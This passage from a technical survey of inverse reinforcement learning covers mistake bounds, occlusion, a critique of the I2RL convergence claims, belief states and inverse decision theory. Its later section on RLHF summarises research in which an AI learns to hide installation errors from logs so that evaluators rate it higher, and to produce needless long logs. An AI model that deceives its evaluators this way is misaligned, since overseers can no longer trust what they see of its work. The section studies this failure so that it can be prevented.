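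2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

if every weight lies between −1 and 1 and the absolute feature expectations of any policy add up to at most 1. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 1,064 mistakes, however many tasks there are and even if an adversary chooses them. Some dependence on d is unavoidable, since an adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. If the learner can choose the tasks itself, it can test all the weights in parallel by binary search, and on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough.

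For the optimal commuter with θ between −3 and 3, the ellipsoid is an interval, and each mistake cuts its length by at least half. The learner can lose more than 0.1 on at most five days, whatever the tolls are. The earlier day, when it lost 0.9 after an accurate observation, would count toward that limit.

The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. After a thousand identical tasks without a mistake, the learner may have learned very little about the weights that the next task depends on. But if no possible task could lead to another mistake, every weight at the centre is within ε of its true value.

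A real person would show a single trajectory, which is a noisy sample of her policy. Amin and colleagues therefore have her start from the state where the learner went wrong, since a trajectory from the beginning might never reach it. The learner averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. In the example with ten weights, each batch contains 34 mistakes if δ = 0.05. The bound on mistakes then grows as d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The method still assumes that the person notices every serious mistake and demonstrates optimal behaviour. A wrong demonstration can permanently cut away the true weights.

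Online inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field, limits the total loss instead of the number of mistakes, and a simple method tolerates imperfect demonstrators. The learner sees what the person does in every round and moves its weights a small step in the direction of g, now computed from her actual choice:

ŵ_new = ŵ + ηg

The learner's choice was the best one for ŵ, so ŵ·g ≤ 0, and its shortfall w·g is at most (w − ŵ)·g. Expanding the squared distance to the true weights gives

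‖w − ŵ_new‖² = ‖w − ŵ‖² − 2η(w − ŵ)·g + η²‖g‖²

A large shortfall therefore moves the weights closer to the true weights if the step is small enough. If D is at least the initial distance to the true weights, G is at least the length of every g, and η = D/(G√T), then summing over T rounds gives a total shortfall of at most DG√T.

With D = 3 and G = 1, the commuter's learner falls short of her by at most 95 in total over 1,000 days, or 0.095 a day. Over 10,000 days, with η chosen for that number of days, the bound is 0.03 a day. The derivation doesn't assume that her choices are optimal or use any other model of how she chooses. But the bound compares the learner only with what she actually did, so a learner that copies her mistakes also satisfies it.

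## When the learner sees only part of the behaviour

So far, we have assumed that the learner sees everything the demonstrator does on each recorded trip. A robot watching from a fixed position misses some of it. If the choices it misses differ from the ones it sees, more data only make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose a camera records all of the commuter's trips by route A but only half of her trips by route B. She still takes A with probability 0.731. If the learner ignores the trips it can't see, its estimate of her preference tends to

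log(0.731 / (0.5 × 0.269)) = 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69

instead of 1. The standard error is about 0.30 after 100 days and 0.03 after 10,000, but the estimate still settles on 1.69.

A learner that knows the camera's coverage can correct for this by dividing each route's count by the share of its trips that the camera records. Doubling the B count subtracts log 2 from the estimate, which then tends to 1. If the learner also knows that she drives every day, it can count each day without a sighting as a trip by B. This lowers the standard error after 100 days to 0.23, the same as if the camera had recorded every trip.

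The correction depends on an accurate coverage figure. If the learner assumes the camera records 60% of B trips, the estimate tends to 1.18. If the coverage is unknown, a preference of 1 with half of the B trips hidden fits the visible trips as well as a preference of 1.69 with none hidden.

### Filling in the gaps

Robotics has a similar problem, called occlusion, in which the learner sees some states perfectly and others not at all. An early method by Bogert and Doshi compared the demonstrator and the model only in the visible states. In 2016, they and two colleagues proposed a method called latent maximum entropy, which fills in the hidden parts instead.

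Write Y for the visible part of a trajectory and Z for a possible hidden part. The method looks for the distribution P over complete trajectories that has the highest entropy while matching, for every feature k, the average

φ̂_k = (1/N) Σ_Y Σ_Z P(Z | Y; θ) · Σ_t γ^t φ_k(s_t, a_t)

over N partly visible trajectories. Here θ is the vector of reward weights, and the last sum runs over the steps of the completed trajectory. The target φ̂_k depends on the weights that the learner is trying to find, so the method alternates between two steps:

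1. The E-step uses the current weights to work out how likely each completion is, and averages the features over the completions. In practice, it samples completions at random.
2. The M-step treats these averages as if the learner had observed them, and fits new weights by ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

Suppose the camera also misses a fifth of the A trips. In 1,000 days it would typically record 585 trips by A and 134 by B, leaving 281 blank days. The visible trips alone give an estimate of 1.47. Given that estimate and the known coverage, the probability that a blank day was a trip by A is 0.64, so the E-step assigns 179 blank days to A and 102 to B. The M-step then gives log(764/236), or about 1.17. Repeating the two steps gives 1.06, then 1.02, and the estimate approaches 1.

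The coverage is essential here too. A learner that treated blank days like any others would assign 81% of them to A, the same share as among the visible trips, and its estimate would stay at 1.47. Under occlusion, the learner knows which states it can't see, so it can infer that the hidden steps took place in those states.

In larger problems, the two steps can settle on a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves the solution even though better weights exist elsewhere. The 2016 method therefore starts from several random sets of weights and keeps the solution with the highest entropy.

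### Learning in sessions

Arora and colleagues introduced incremental IRL, or I2RL, for learners that receive data in instalments and have no time to start again. In each session, the learner takes in some new trajectories and revises its previous estimate without storing the old data. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, give the update for latent maximum entropy. If N trajectories came before session i and n arrive in it, then

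φ̂_k(1 to i) = [N · φ̂_k(1 to i − 1) + n · φ̂_k(i)] / (N + n)

The learner needs to remember only N, the old averages and the old weights, which serve as the starting point for the next fit.

When the learner sees all of the behaviour, this shortcut loses no accuracy. The features of an old trajectory don't depend on the weights, so the running average equals the average over all the data. Under occlusion, the old averages include completions that the learner guessed using earlier weights and never revises.

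For example, suppose the camera works on a random 30% of days and all sessions are equally long. In the first session, the commuter happens to take route A on 90% of the visible days, and in every later session on 73.1%. After 100 sessions, a learner that reprocessed all its data would estimate that she takes A on 73.3% of days. The incremental learner estimates 76.9%, because it filled in the early hidden days with estimates that were too high. This error fades slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of sessions raised to the power 0.3, where 0.3 is the share of days that are visible.

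### The quantity that is supposed to rise

The abstract of the 2018 preprint promises "monotonically improving performance with more demonstration data". The 2019 paper repeats the claim, as do Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *I2RL*, the journal version. The lemma behind it is about likelihood. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the average log-likelihood, under weights θ, of the visible data from sessions 1 to i. With θ_i as the weights learned in session i, the 2019 lemma is

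ℓ_i(θ_i) − ℓ_{i−1}(θ_{i−1}) > 0 when N is much larger than n

The 2018 version has ≥ instead of >. Neither version covers the regret or the distance from the true weights, and the previous section showed that both can get worse while the fit improves.

The lemma is also false as stated, because it compares the fit to two different sets of data. The fully visible commuter took route A on 73 of 100 days. If she takes route B on day 101, the best average log-likelihood that any weights can achieve falls from −0.583 to −0.590, because her record has become less predictable.

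The expected average log-likelihood moves in the opposite direction to the one claimed. After one day, the commuter's learner can fit the record perfectly, so the average log-likelihood is 0. Its expected value is −0.27 after two days and approaches −0.58 as more days are added. The leave-one-out argument from the previous section applies to a learner that sees everything and maximises the likelihood exactly. The best achievable average log-likelihood is a convex function of the observed feature averages, so its expected value cannot rise with more independent trajectories.

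*Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations* (Arora, 2023) gives the full proof. Arora writes the change in likelihood as a function of the new weights and asserts that this function is concave and has its minimum, roughly zero, where the new weights equal the old ones. But a concave function curves downwards, so a flat point is a maximum. If the old weights were the best for the old data and the new session is negligible, the argument shows only that the likelihood hardly changes. The proof also omits a term for the uncertainty about the hidden parts, which can change from session to session. Elsewhere in the thesis, Arora advises users not to stop learning because of a temporary drop in the likelihood.

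When the learner sees everything, a weaker claim holds: the new weights fit all the data so far at least as well as the old weights do. Under occlusion, alternating E-steps and M-steps in the standard way would preserve this property, even if the process ended at a local optimum, because no round can lower the likelihood. But each E-step would have to cover all the data using the current weights, and I2RL reprocesses only the new session.

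The camera that works on 30% of days is a counterexample. After ten sessions, the incremental learner estimates that the commuter takes A on 80.8% of days, although she took it on only 74.8% of the visible days. If she takes A on 85% of the visible days in the eleventh session, the learner's estimate rises to 80.9%, while the best fit to all the visible days is 75.7%, so the update makes the fit to the accumulated data slightly worse.

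### The error bounds

For full observability, Arora and colleagues state that after N trajectories

ℓ(θ_E) − ℓ(θ_i) ≤ 2Kε/(1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − 2K exp(−2Nε²). Here θ_E is the vector of true weights, each between 0 and 1, and K is the number of features. For partial observability, the bound becomes

ℓ(θ_E) − ℓ(θ_i) ≤ 2K(ε + ε_s)/(1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − 2K exp(−2Nε²) − 2K exp(−2n_s ε_s²), where n_s is the number of completions sampled in the E-step and ε_s is the error allowed for them. The theorems of 2018 look different but reduce to these after a change of units.

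The proof starts like Abbeel and Ng's, using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error of all K feature averages. Arora lists independence between features as an assumption, but this step doesn't need it. The proof then relaxes the maximum-entropy problem so that the model must match each average only to within ε/(1 − γ), and applies a theorem by Dudík, Phillips and Schapire about such problems.

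A learner that maximises the likelihood exactly fits its own data at least as well as the true weights do, so the first bound holds trivially. The Hoeffding step can give a more useful bound for new trajectories. Suppose transitions are deterministic, the model is correct, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Then, for any fixed weights, the average log-likelihood on the learner's data differs from its expected value on new data by at most ε/(1 − γ). Applying this to the true and the learned weights shows that the KL divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour to the learned model is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound is smaller by a factor of K, and it does shrink as data accumulate.

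In the patrol experiments described below, K = 6 and γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.1 and ε_s = 0.05, Arora and colleagues calculate that 239 trajectories are enough for 80% confidence. The resulting bound on the difference in log-likelihood is 180. Each trajectory had five steps, so no feature total could exceed 5, and the average log-likelihood over such trajectories could differ by at most 10 between any two allowed sets of weights. Weights chosen at random would therefore satisfy the bound. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 14 million trajectories and as many sampled completions.

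A more basic problem with the theorem for partial observability is that its proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality bounds how far the sampled completions differ from what the current weights predict, but the proof uses it to bound how far they differ from what the demonstrator did. With the camera that sees 80% of A trips and 50% of B trips, and a current estimate of 1.47, unlimited sampling would assign 64% of blank days to route A, while the true figure is 52%. The share of behaviour that the learner can see also doesn't appear in the bound, and Arora and colleagues use the same 239 trajectories for 30% and 70% visibility.

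This theorem also may not hold if a session reaches only a local optimum, because the proof assumes that θ_i solves the session's problem. I2RL continues from the previous weights instead of restarting from several random ones, so a poor solution in one session can carry over to the next.

Arora's thesis adds a "no-regret" theorem, where regret is the average log-likelihood lost per session, not the reward lost. If the learner's tolerance in session i is proportional to 1/i, the average loss over T sessions falls roughly as log T/T. Arora notes that the theorem fails if any session gets stuck in a local optimum. The guaranteed probability of success also drops to zero when sessions are of equal size, because sampling error falls only as 1/√i and the tolerance eventually becomes too strict for the data. Tightening the tolerance as √(log i/i) would avoid this when the learner sees everything,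 and the average loss would still vanish, though more slowly.

### Slipping past a patrol

Arora and colleagues tested I2RL on a robot that has to reach a goal without being spotted by two patrolling robots. It watches them from a fixed position, infers the reward function behind their patrols, predicts their movements and chooses when to move. Each patroller sees up to three grid cells ahead. The model of a patroller has 124 states, four actions and six reward features, one for moving to a new cell and five for turning around in different parts of the hallway. The true weights are 0.57 for moving and 0.43 for turning around in one of the five parts.

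Each session supplied one trajectory of five steps, and each reported figure is an average over 100 simulated trials. The experiments compared I2RL with the batch method, which processes all the trajectories at once. I2RL was slightly less accurate at first, but the two methods became about equally accurate as data accumulated. I2RL was also up to four times faster. It was slower when each session started from random weights, so part of the speed came from reusing the previous session's weights.

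Speed matters because the robot has a time limit, which allows for watching, learning and two rounds of the patrol. With 30% of the states visible, the batch method ran out of time in more than half of the trials, while I2RL did so in fewer than 4%. When the robot could see everything, I2RL reached the goal undetected in about 65% of trials, compared with at most 40% for the batch method. Timeouts can't explain most of that difference, because the batch method timed out in only about 10% of trials with full visibility. Arora and colleagues mention other factors but don't identify them.

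The experiments also used physical robots in a real hallway, where the learner saw less than 30% of the patrol. I2RL succeeded in close to 40% of attempts, more often than the batch method. In a larger building, where the learner saw about 18% of the patrol, I2RL succeeded in up to 35% of attempts, about ten percentage points more than the batch method. The true weights for the larger building were 1, −1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The −1, which discourages entering rooms, violates the theorems' assumption that every weight lies between 0 and 1, but Arora still applies the sample-size calculation to this case.

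These results are decent evidence that I2RL saves time without losing much accuracy. They don't show whether an individual learner improves from session to session, because averages over 100 trials can rise steadily even if the learner gets worse at some point in many of them.

### When the camera makes mistakes

A camera can also record the wrong route. If it does so on 10% of days, it records route A 68.5% of the time, and a learner that treats the records as accurate estimates a preference of 0.78. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true frequency of route A, which is (0.685 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.731. A learner that assumes an error rate of 5% estimates a preference of 0.87. The learner can't infer the error rate from the recorded routes alone, because a perfect camera and a weaker preference would also produce 68.5%.

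Arora, Doshi and Banerjee propose RIMEO, a method that tries to learn the error rates, in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*. RIMEO describes each observation by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an onion is blemished or whether a hand moves to a bin. Each feature has an unknown probability of being read correctly. The method assumes that errors in different features are independent, so the probability of an observation given the truth is a product with one factor for each feature. RIMEO chooses the highest-entropy distribution among those that agree with the confidence scores of the image-recognition software, then treats the true trajectory as hidden data, as I2RL does.

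The paper claims monotone convergence from the same kind of lemma, with nearly the same proof, so the same objections apply. In the error bound, ε + ε_s becomes

ε + ε_s + L·M·ε_o

where L is the length of the longest trajectory, M the number of observation features and ε_o the error in the estimated observation probabilities. With trajectories of three steps and eight features, as in one of the experiments, an ε_o of 0.05 contributes 1.2. That exceeds the largest error possible on this scale, which is 1. To bring the contribution down to 0.1 with 90% confidence, the learner would need about 215,000 observations, given the experiment's 11 reward features.

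Arora and colleagues also assume that the estimated observation probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate. This requires the software's confidence scores to be right on average. If the scores average 95% but the software is correct only 90% of the time, longer recordings won't reveal the error. The proof also requires every observation feature to appear in the first session.

In the main experiment, RIMEO learned from videos of a person sorting onions and then controlled a simulated robot arm. Its policy agreed with the person's actions in 96% of states, compared with about 70% for a simpler method that assumed the observations were accurate and 48% for a neural-network method called AIRL. When sorting 24 onions, half of them blemished, RIMEO put eight blemished onions and one good one in the bin, while the simpler method put in eight blemished onions and three good ones. A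 difference of two onions is weak evidence of better sorting, but the gap in agreement is substantial.

Arora's thesis also describes robust-AIRL, which doesn't need hand-designed reward features but requires the noise model in advance. In a patrol task with misread movements, its success rate was 59–66%, compared with 45–53% for ordinary AIRL (95% confidence intervals). Arora doesn't prove an error bound for this method.

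### Inferring the state from its effects

In control engineering, the learner often sees only some measurements of a moving system, such as its position but not its speed. Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study linear systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x is the state, u the demonstrator's control and y what the learner measures along with u. The demonstrator minimises the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time, and the learner knows A, B and C but not the cost matrices Q and R.

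The learner runs a simulation of the system and keeps correcting it using the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. If the measurements are sufficient to reconstruct the state, the learner can choose the corrections so that the error in its state estimate shrinks exponentially. At the same time, it adjusts the cost weights until the demonstrator's control looks optimal. It has to know one weight in advance to fix the scale of the cost.

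They prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones if the data are persistently exciting. Write g(t) for the matrix that multiplies the unknown weights in the optimality equations at time t. The condition is that there are positive numbers α₁, α₂ and d such that, for every t,

α₁I ≤ ∫ g(τ)ᵀg(τ) dτ ≤ α₂I

with the integral running from t to t + d. In other words, every stretch of length d has to contain some information about every weight. This is a demand on the variety of the data, and a long recording may not meet it.

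A successful demonstrator tends to violate the condition, because an optimal controller for this kind of cost normally brings the system to rest. After that, x, u and g are all close to zero, and further recording adds almost no information. Self and colleagues therefore propose a second version that stores informative past data and keeps using them. This version guarantees that the errors stay bounded when new data stop being informative, but convergence to the true weights still requires the stronger condition.

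Some ambiguities remain no matter how varied the data are. Suppose the demonstrator pushes a cart to a target, and the state is the cart's position and velocity. Adding a cost proportional to position times velocity changes the total cost by an amount that depends only on where the cart starts, because velocity is the rate of change of position. This is another example of potential shaping. If the learner allows for such a cost, g contains no information about its weight and can never be persistently exciting. Ruling the cost out in advance removes this ambiguity, provided the demonstrator has no such preference.

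### When the demonstrator knows more

The learner may see every action but not the information that led to it. Suppose the commuter listens to a traffic report that the learner can't hear. On one day in five, the report warns of a jam that makes route A worse by 3, so on those days she prefers B by 2 and takes A 12% of the time. Over all days, she takes A 61% of the time, and a learner that doesn't know about the report infers a preference of 0.44 for A.

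If the learner is given how often jams occur and how bad they are for her, it can treat them as hidden data and recover her usual preference of 1. If it is given only how often they occur, the same 61% fits any usual preference from 0.44, with harmless jams, to 1.16, with jams so bad that she never takes A during one.

Even if the learner knew her preferences perfectly, it couldn't match her performance without access to the report. Its best policy would be to always take A, which earns 0.4 a day more than always taking B. She earns 0.54 more, despite her mistakes, because the report lets her avoid the jams.

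## When the person observed lacks information

Unlike the commuter with the traffic report, people often know less than the learner does, and a choice that looks like a mistake may then be the best one available to them. Suppose the commuter prefers route A by 1 as before, a jam makes A worse by 3, and jams occur on one day in five. She can't see the road before she leaves, so she relies on an app that is right 80% of the time. Half of its jam warnings are false alarms. After a warning, A is worse than B by 0.5 on average, so she takes B. When the app reports a clear road, the chance of a jam is 5.9%, so she takes A.

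Suppose the learner observes the road but has no information about the app. In its data, she takes route B on a fifth of the clear days and route A on a fifth of the jammed ones. If the learner assumes she is optimal, the only rewards that fit this behavior make the two routes equally good on both kinds of day.

A learner that also sees the app's reports does much better. It can infer that her usual preference for A is between 0.059 and 0.5 times as strong as her dislike of a jam. If she had seen the road herself, her choices would have shown only that this ratio is between 0 and 1. Her uncertainty therefore makes her choices more informative, if the learner knows what she believed.

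### Belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such situations. It adds to an MDP a set of observations, the probability O(z | s′, a) of observing z when action a has led to state s′, and a starting belief. A belief state b gives the demonstrator's probability for each possible state. After she takes action a and observes z, Bayes' rule turns it into

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a)b(s) / P(z | b, a)

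where the sum runs over the previous states s, and P(z | b, a) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in her history that matters for the future, so an optimal policy needs only the belief to choose an action.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng to this setting. The learner is given the whole POMDP except for the reward, along with either the demonstrator's policy or trajectories of her actions and observations. It can then repeat her belief updates to compute what she believed at every step.

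The computation is much harder in a POMDP than in an MDP. With five actions and six possible observations, there are about 590 trillion possible histories after ten steps. Beliefs summarise these histories, but a belief over 100 states consists of 99 continuous numbers. Unlike a finite MDP, a POMDP also has infinitely many deterministic policies. To confirm that a reward makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, the learner would have to compare it with all of them at every belief.

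Choi and Kim replace this with a finite list of checks. They represent the demonstrator's policy as a kind of flow chart, in which each node prescribes an action and has an arrow to a next node for each possible observation. One version of their method considers every single-step deviation, which gives 50 million alternatives for a chart with ten nodes, five actions and six observations. Another version changes only one arrow at a time, which reduces the number to at most 600 if the chart uses every action. Both versions test the alternatives only at a sample of the beliefs that the demonstrator can reach.

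A reward must pass these checks to make her policy optimal, but passing them does not guarantee that it will. Many rewards pass, including one that is zero everywhere, so Choi and Kim choose among them with a heuristic like Ng and Russell's.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, avoid the planning problem by studying single yes-or-no decisions. They study inverse decision theory, which uses a person's decisions under uncertainty to infer how she weighs different mistakes. It is a special case of IRL in a POMDP with two states and two actions.

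Laidlaw and Russell's main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. For each patient she sees some evidence x, which implies a probability q(x) of a heart attack. There are four possible outcomes, since the patient may or may not be ill and the doctor may or may not treat. Laidlaw and Russell show that only one combination of the four losses affects her decisions. We can therefore assign a loss of c to a needless treatment, 1 − c to a missed heart attack, and zero to the other two outcomes. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, c is 0.1.

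Treating a patient has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). The first is no larger than the second exactly when q ≥ c, so an optimal doctor treats every patient whose probability q is at least c.

If every diagnosis is certain, q is always 0 or 1, and every doctor treats the ill patients and sends the others home, whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any ε below 1/4 and any method, there is a value of c for which the method has an error of at least ε with probability at least one half, even with unlimited data.

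Uncertain cases bracket c between the highest probability she left untreated and the lowest she treated. If the probabilities of n patients are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the bracket is about 2/n wide on average, or 0.02 for 100 patients. More generally, any estimate inside the bracket is within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ after

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

patients. Here p_c is the density of patients near the threshold, meaning that a share of at least p_c ε of them falls within ε of c on each side. The learner needs only one patient in each of these two ranges, so the bound follows from the same argument that earlier gave the number of trajectories needed to see every state.

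With evenly spread patients, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 369 patients. Halving ε only doubles the bound, whereas it quadruples the bound for the soft-optimal commuter. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, and the lower bound for these numbers is 29 patients.

The varying evidence is useful in the same way as a varying toll on route A. The toll at which an optimal commuter switches to B reveals how strongly she prefers A. But the variation must include cases near the threshold. If the doctor's c is 0.1 and the uncertain patients all have probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, her decisions show only that c is no higher than about 0.4.

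As with any demonstrator the learner assumes is optimal, a single slip, such as forgetting to treat a patient whose probability is 0.9, can mean that no value of c fits.

### Doctors who ignore part of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for doctors who make systematic errors. Suppose a doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, and sets the best treatment threshold they allow. A patient's full record implies a 60% chance of a heart attack, but those two measurements alone imply 5%. Since 5% is below c = 0.1, she doesn't treat him. A learner that assumes she used the full record infers that c is above 0.6, which is wrong. A learner given the list of data she used infers only that c is above 0.05, which is correct.

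When the learner knows the restriction, the earlier bound still holds, with q calculated from the evidence the doctor uses. It also holds for other restricted sets of rules, as long as raising c never changes a decision from not treating to treating.

If the learner doesn't know what she ignores, the number of patients it needs is of order

(α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the variety of rules she might be using. For some problems of this kind, growth of 1/ε² is unavoidable. If she uses only a few features, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of features she could have used.

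The number α comes from a further assumption that any habit that nearly reproduces her decisions can also nearly reproduce those she would make if her c were slightly different. Without this assumption, two different habits might explain the same decisions with different values of c. If her c rose from 0.10 to 0.11, for example, she would stop treating a group of patients of whom between 10% and 11% have heart attacks. A habit that picks out nearly the same group must therefore imply nearly the same c.

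If we know only that the doctor is close to optimal, we can't determine c precisely. With evenly spread patients, a threshold that is wrong by 0.1 raises her expected loss by 0.005 per patient. So if we observe a threshold of 0.3 and know only that her loss is within 0.005 of the minimum, c could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Observing more patients would let us estimate the threshold more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow this range.

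### False beliefs that look like preferences

All these results assume that the learner knows the probabilities the doctor acts on. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the learner know the true joint distribution of evidence and illness, though they acknowledge that the learner rarely does.

Suppose the doctor's c is 0.2, meaning she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment, but she believes small risks are twice as large as they are. She treats everyone whose true probability is at least 0.1. The learner's estimate converges quickly to 0.1, which would mean she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad. If she wrote down her own probability for each patient, the learner could use those instead of the true probabilities and would find the correct threshold of 0.2.

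The same problem affects Laidlaw and Russell's proposal to test for unfairness by estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. A difference in c could mean that the doctor cares less about mistakes in one group, or that she misjudges that group's risks.

A learner can try to infer beliefs and preferences together, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) do in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In one of their examples, a man takes the longer of two routes to a vegetarian café. The short route passes a doughnut shop, and the long one passes a noodle shop that is closed. He may have wanted to avoid being tempted by doughnuts, he may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed, or he may just have been careless about his route.

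The learner computes a joint posterior over what the person values, what he believes, how he discounts the future and how noisy his choices are. If he was confident that the noodle shop was open, his route suggests that he likes noodles, but if he knew it was closed, the route gives no information about whether he likes them.

When forty people wrote explanations of the same walk, the three types they gave most often were also the three that the model rated highest. This is evidence that the model's inferences about such cases resemble people's, but not that either are right about the walker. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

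A false belief causes less lasting error if the person eventually corrects it. Suppose that for her first 50 days, the original commuter wrongly thinks route A is closed, and afterwards she takes it 73.1% of the time. The true value of her preference is 1, and the estimate is about 0.82 after 1,000 days and 0.98 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that no guarantee is possible in some cases where the demonstrator's average regret merely falls to zero over time.

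### Evaluators who see only part of an AI's work

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares examples of the system's behaviour, the developers fit a reward function to her choices, and the system learns to maximise it. Her choices can reflect mistaken beliefs here too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved of its behaviour because they believed it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball.

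*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluator sees only an observation o of each trajectory. She forms a belief about what happened and judges o by its expected return under that belief. Her choices between observations are soft-optimal. If the developers assume she saw each trajectory in full, they learn how good each trajectory looks to her and train the system to maximise that.

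In one of their examples, an AI installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The AI can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds 60% of the time. Trying to install is worth 1 on average if errors are logged and 0.6 if they are hidden, so the AI should let errors be logged.

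If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the AI never tried. She therefore values a hidden failure at −0.6. Hiding errors appears to be worth 2.76 on average, so training reinforces it. In this example, hiding errors would stop looking better only if she were at least 83% sure that an omission meant a hidden failure.

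Suspicion can also backfire. In another example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, unless the AI chooses to produce long logs, which the evaluator dislikes. Suppose installation succeeds 90% of the time, success is worth 5, failure is worth −5, and long logs subtract 1. When the log shows nothing, a sceptical evaluator believes the installation succeeded with probability 0.5, and a trusting one believes it did with probability 0.9. The table gives the average value of each policy.

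| Policy | True value | Value to a sceptical evaluator | Value to a trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logs | 4 | 1.75 | 3.55 |
| Install with long logs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't install | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The sceptic's feedback teaches the AI to produce long logs, and the trusting evaluator's feedback teaches it not to install anything.

Lang and colleagues call the two kinds of failure deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better to the evaluator than the optimal policy does, partly because she overestimates it more. In overjustification, a policy has less true value than the optimal policy, but the evaluator underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues prove that a learned policy must show at least one of these failures if observations are a fixed function of the state, the learned policy is suboptimal, and the optimal policy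 looks worse to the evaluator.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's, or its average underestimate must be smaller.

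The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the AI chooses its actions and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. Her errors would then average out for every policy, even if she saw nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### When the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and colleagues prove that if the developers know what the evaluator believes after each observation and take this into account, the learner can use unlimited comparisons to determine the return of every trajectory up to a constant and an "ambiguity". The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the returns that some change to the reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she observes.

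Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. In the first software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks each is equally likely, values of 5 with the setting and 5 without it fit her feedback as well as 105 and −95. An AI trained on the second pair would hide errors even though the model of the evaluator was exactly right. In the example with long logs, the feedback determines all the returns up to a constant, so this ambiguity disappears.

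Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four cases. A version given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

If there is no ambiguity, the error in the inferred returns is at most a constant times the error in the assumed beliefs. This constant can be very large when two different return functions would produce almost the same feedback.

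Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs by a few features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability, because a real evaluator doesn't have a probability for every possible sequence of states. Her feedback is the sum of the features she believes to be present, each multiplied by how much she values it. The learner can infer the true returns if adding and scaling the feature lists the evaluator believes in can produce the true feature list of every possible sequence.

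In their main example, an evaluator reviews several pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. If she never notices any vulnerability, a learner can't tell from her feedback how much she minds them, so a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits it as well as one that penalises them. Suppose instead that she notices a vulnerability in another piece, and that valid code is worth 1 to her and a vulnerability −10. She then gives that piece −9 and gives 1 to the piece whose vulnerability she missed. A learner that knows what she noticed infers the correct −10, and can work out that the piece she scored 1 is really worth −9 too. If the learner assumes that she noticed both vulnerabilities, it estimates by least squares that a vulnerability is worth −5.

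### How much the learner must know about beliefs

The favourable results, unlike the unfavourable ones, assume that the learner knows what the person believed when she chose. If the learner is wrong about those beliefs, more data can make it confident in the wrong preference. Even if it is right, the beliefs must vary enough to reveal the preference. They don't if a doctor is certain of every diagnosis or an evaluator never notices a vulnerability.

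Lang and Forré show that the learner doesn't need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A model that "covers" the true one is enough, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any reward in it that fits the feedback gives the correct returns. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A more flexible model is therefore more likely to cover the true one, but may also leave more of the returns undetermined.

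Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, which may include human concepts. A second version would have to share the evaluator's blind spots. Developers might get one by prompting the AI model to think like a typical evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. Their theorems also assume that the learner has exact feedback on every observation, so the theorems don't establish how much feedback a real learner would need.

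## When the model of human choice is wrong

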